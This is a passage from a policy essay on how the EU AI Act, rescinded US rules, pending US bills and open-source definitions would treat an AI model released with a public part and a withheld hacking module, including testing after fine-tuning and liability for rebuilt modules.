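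Under the guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. A licence like the one on Mistral's Voxtral TTS would therefore fail, regardless of which weights were released. The developer also must not charge for the model, though it may sell optional extras that leave the free version usable. The hacking module looks like one, since the public part works without it, but a regulator could argue that the free part is mainly an advertisement for the paid one.

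The exemption would save the company less work than it might expect, because the complete model is also on the market through the company's own servers, and that version is not open-source. The company would have to document the complete model anyway, and most of that documentation would also cover the public part.

The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act and has been in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and banned "nudification" apps. Neither change affects the open-source exemption.

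### Is the public part a model of its own?

A smaller version of the company's model qualifies if it counts as a separate model, because all of its parameters are public, but not if "the model" means the complete network, because some of that network's parameters are secret.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how it reaches the market. The public part can write, translate and program with the module off, so it fits that definition by itself. However, the guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. The public part and the complete model came from the same run, which suggests that they are two forms of one model.

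Treating the public part and the withheld module as a single model works better for deciding which models carry systemic risk. Otherwise a developer whose complete model took 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations could attribute 3% of them to a module, withhold it, and present the rest as a model just under the threshold. For openness, it makes more sense to treat the public part as a separate model, because people can run, study and alter it without the module. But the Act uses one definition for both purposes, and the guidelines do not settle which reading applies. The Commission could help by adding a partly released model to the guidelines' examples.

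The exemption would apply differently to other kinds of partial release. It would not cover the open layers of a SOLID model, because they do not run on their own and so are hardly a model. A model with a secret permutation key is harder to classify. All its weights are public, so its developer could claim to meet the condition on parameters. But the key determines how the weights fit together in the more capable version, so it is arguably part of the architecture, and the Act also requires information on the architecture.

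### American reports and a rescinded export rule

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to dealing with partial release, through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large models that were highly capable at dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such capability, even if the developer had added safeguards. The public part of the company's model could therefore have been covered even if it was bad at hacking when published, as long as a little fine-tuning would make it good. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

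The same order commissioned the 2024 report on open models by the telecommunications agency NTIA. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became large enough. It did not call for restrictions. It assessed marginal risk, which is the danger a new open model adds beyond that from closed models, other technologies and already published models. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

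The agency acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after release, because most research on open models uses ones that are already public. Partial release can help. Vetted users can work with the hacking module on the company's servers, so the company and its regulator can learn what the module adds before anyone decides whether to publish it, but they learn much less about what strangers will do to the public part.

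In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind it. The rule did not restrict published weights. If the company's model had been ten times larger, its public part would have been exempt, but the module would probably have counted as unpublished weights of a controlled model. The company would then have needed a licence to send the module as a file to a vetted bank in Brazil, but answering the bank's questions from a server in Virginia would not have exported any weights.

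### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, none of the three serious federal proposals on frontier AI had become law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The Trump administration also has a framework for reviewing models, which Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls de facto licensing. As of October, the framework was unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

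In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal proposal that addresses weights most extensively. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte. The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the company's model, although the EU places that model in its strictest category.

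The July text would cover a model ten times larger. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report with the results of that assessment no later than the release. The text would also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part" without registering. On a plain reading, publishing only some of the weights would not exempt a developer from either duty. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications.

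Giving vetted security firms the module would also count as deployment under the July text, because they would use it for their work. The definition excludes access primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so giving the module to an auditor would not count.

It is less clear how the bill would treat knowledge that people can get from another open model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The company could therefore point to a textbook on hacking, but not to a rival's downloadable model. Yet for help with making weapons, including cyber weapons, the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available". Help from a rival's free model might well count as publicly available, which would support the company's case against the regulator.

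The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Such an order would work well against the module, which the company could switch off in minutes, but not against copies of the public part that people had already downloaded.

Two newer proposals would give the government a larger role before a model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. According to Targeted News Service, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal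 or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the act as a "floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

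Hashim and colleagues describe no separate procedure for open weights in any of the three. A licensing system would need one for a partly released model, because permission to host the complete model should not imply permission to publish most of it. The company could apply for both permissions on the same day, but the regulator could later reverse only the decision to allow hosting.

### Whether a partial release is open

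The best-known definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The organisation argues that published weights alone do not give people these freedoms. Developers must also publish the training code and the training data or, where the law prevents them from publishing the data, a full account of it.

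The definition also applies to separate components, so the public part of a model can be judged by itself. Here the public part would fail, since the company has published weights but no training code or data. If the company published those too, the public part would probably qualify as an open-source model, though the complete model would not.

The more fully a developer meets the definition, the more it weakens the protection against misuse that it gets from withholding the module. The public weights came from a training run that included the hacking material, so a full account of the data would have to describe that material. That description and the training code would together be a good set of instructions for rebuilding the module.

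FlexOlmo avoids this problem because its shared part depends on nothing private. Ai2 could publish the code and data for that part without revealing anything about an expert that its owner later withdrew. Among designs that withhold part of a model, FlexOlmo seems to fit the definition best, though it does little to prevent misuse.

The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation's AI group promotes, grades releases instead of passing or failing them. Its lowest class, "Open Model", requires the final parameters, the architecture and basic documentation, all under open licences. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data. The framework separates completeness from licensing, which suits cases such as MegaTTS3, an incomplete release with an open licence. The company's public part could reach the lowest class if it were documented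 as a model in its own right.

People disagree about whether to call a partly released model open. The case for doing so comes from ordinary software, where many companies publish a working open-source program and sell closed extensions to it, a business model called "open core". Programmers who dislike the practice generally accept that the core is open source. NTIA describes a similar arrangement in AI, where the base model is open and a customised product built on it is closed. Users can run, change and share the public part without asking permission.

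The objection is that people tend to apply the word "open" to the whole product. The company will probably announce its model with the complete version's test results, as Mistral did with Voxtral, and people who download the public part will not be able to reproduce them. The user who asked ByteDance for the rest of MegaTTS3 had a similar complaint. Some researchers reserve even the weaker term "open-weight" for models whose weights are all released.

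The objection seems right about the announcements but too strict about the models. A developer could fairly call the public part open-weight if it gave that part its own name, listed what was missing, and published test results for that part alone. Calling the complete model open, or using its scores to promote the public part, would be misleading.

### What to test

A regulator could test the complete model, the public part as released, or the public part after fine-tuning. Suppose it gives the same hacking tasks to all three versions and to the best open model that people can already download. The figures are invented.

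| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 60% |
| Public part as released | 20% |
| Public part after fine-tuning | 50% |
| Best existing open model after the same fine-tuning | 45% |

Because anyone can fine-tune the public part, withholding the module lowers what a capable attacker gets only from 60% to 50%, not to the 20% the company would prefer to advertise. Compared with the open model people can already download, publishing the public part adds five points. By the marginal standard, this is a fairly small risk, mostly because that open model already exists rather than because of the company's precautions.

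The main objection to testing after fine-tuning is that the result depends on how hard the tester tries. The relearning experiments with filtered models suggest that enough data and computing can restore almost any missing subject, so a rule requiring the public part to resist every attack would in effect prohibit publication. A small developer also might not be able to afford a convincing attack on its own model.

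For these reasons the test should have a set budget, but regulators should still require it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models already calls for developers of systemic-risk models to match the techniques that realistic attackers would use. A regulator could specify, for example, a million dollars of computing and all the relevant text on the public internet. It could then compare the result with the cost of reaching the same ability from another open model. The budget should be generous, because attacks will improve after publication.

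Testing the public part only as released would still give some evidence about casual misuse, since many people will never fine-tune the model. The complete model's score is useful for deciding how carefully to vet the firms that use the module. A single score for "the model" would be a poor guide for either purpose.

### Who answers for a rebuilt module

Suppose an anonymous programmer fine-tunes the public part on a billion tokens about hacking and posts a version that is nearly as good as the complete model. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. Apart from the dangerous ability, the company supplied nearly all of that version.

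Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computing. A third of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same rule of thumb as before, the programmer used

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

which is almost 7,000 times too little. The programmer would therefore have no duties as a provider. The company would keep its own, but it could not alter the programmer's version.

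Some draft American laws would hold the programmer responsible. A draft statute by the policy writer Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), a Senate bill, would also treat anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, and would count open-source release as deployment. This is fair in principle, since the programmer chose to add the dangerous ability. But it may not help the hospital, because the programmer may be hard to identify, as with the person who rebuilt ByteDance's encoder and was known only by a pseudonym, and a hobbyist could not pay for the damage anyway.

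The July FRONTIER Act would probably leave more of the responsibility with the developer. It defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm to which the deployment of a model materially contributes. If the company's own tests had shown that fine-tuning restored the ability, the company could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The definition excludes harm that a model causes together with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute". A public part that carried out nearly all of the attack would surely have contributed materially.

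The bill also treats theft and rebuilding differently. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours. Rebuilding a module is not theft, so the developer would not have to report it unless serious harm followed or the developer lost control of its model as the bill defines it. Either event makes the developer's original risk assessment obsolete, so the regulator needs to know about both. Requiring developers to report a working replacement once they learn of it would fix this gap with little added burden.

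The liability rules in the SAFE AI draft seem aimed at a different problem, because they would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital, the attack is intended, so the victim might have to rely on ordinary negligence law. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It holds people responsible as manufacturers if they substantially modify a product and then supply it. However, it exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would probably protect the programmer. The directive compensates only individuals, so injured patients might have a claim but the hospital would not.

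There are good arguments for making the company pay. It profited from the release, knew that publication was permanent, and can buy insurance. Strict liability would also give it a strong reason to test the public part properly. But the law does not usually hold a manufacturer responsible when a stranger deliberately rebuilds its product into a weapon, and few developers would publish anything if any later modification could bankrupt them.

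A negligence standard seems better than either extreme. The company would be liable if it published part of the model without testing that part after reasonable fine-tuning, or despite alarming test results. A careful test that found little danger would protect it from liability even if someone later invented a much better attack.

### Whether withholding should earn lighter duties

If a partial release carries the same duties as a full one, a developer has less reason to build a module. Lighter duties could make the effort worthwhile and might also preserve some of the benefits of open models. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argues that these benefits, including lower costs, reach every sector of the economy, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. A regulator who could only ban the company's release or allow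 it in full would have to give up either those benefits or the protection that the module offers.

If withholding dangerous components earned developers lighter regulation, some might withhold something trivial to qualify. They could remove one adapter, label it the cybersecurity module, and publish a model that was barely less dangerous. The regulator would have to judge what each withheld component contained, which is difficult even for the researchers who build such components. Withholding also makes a model less transparent, and the EU grants its exemption in return for transparency, so it would be odd to grant that exemption for withholding components.

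Lighter duties should therefore depend on what the public part of a model can do after an attack with a stated budget. A developer who withheld a module would qualify only if the public part passed this test. A developer who published every weight of a model that had never learned to hack would also qualify. A company would still have full duties for the complete model on its servers.

The regulator should also say in advance what happens if someone posts a working replacement for the withheld part. The company could still report the replacement, warn likely targets and give more defenders access to the complete model. But it could not make the public part safer after release, so the regulator would have to set any safety requirements for that part beforehand.
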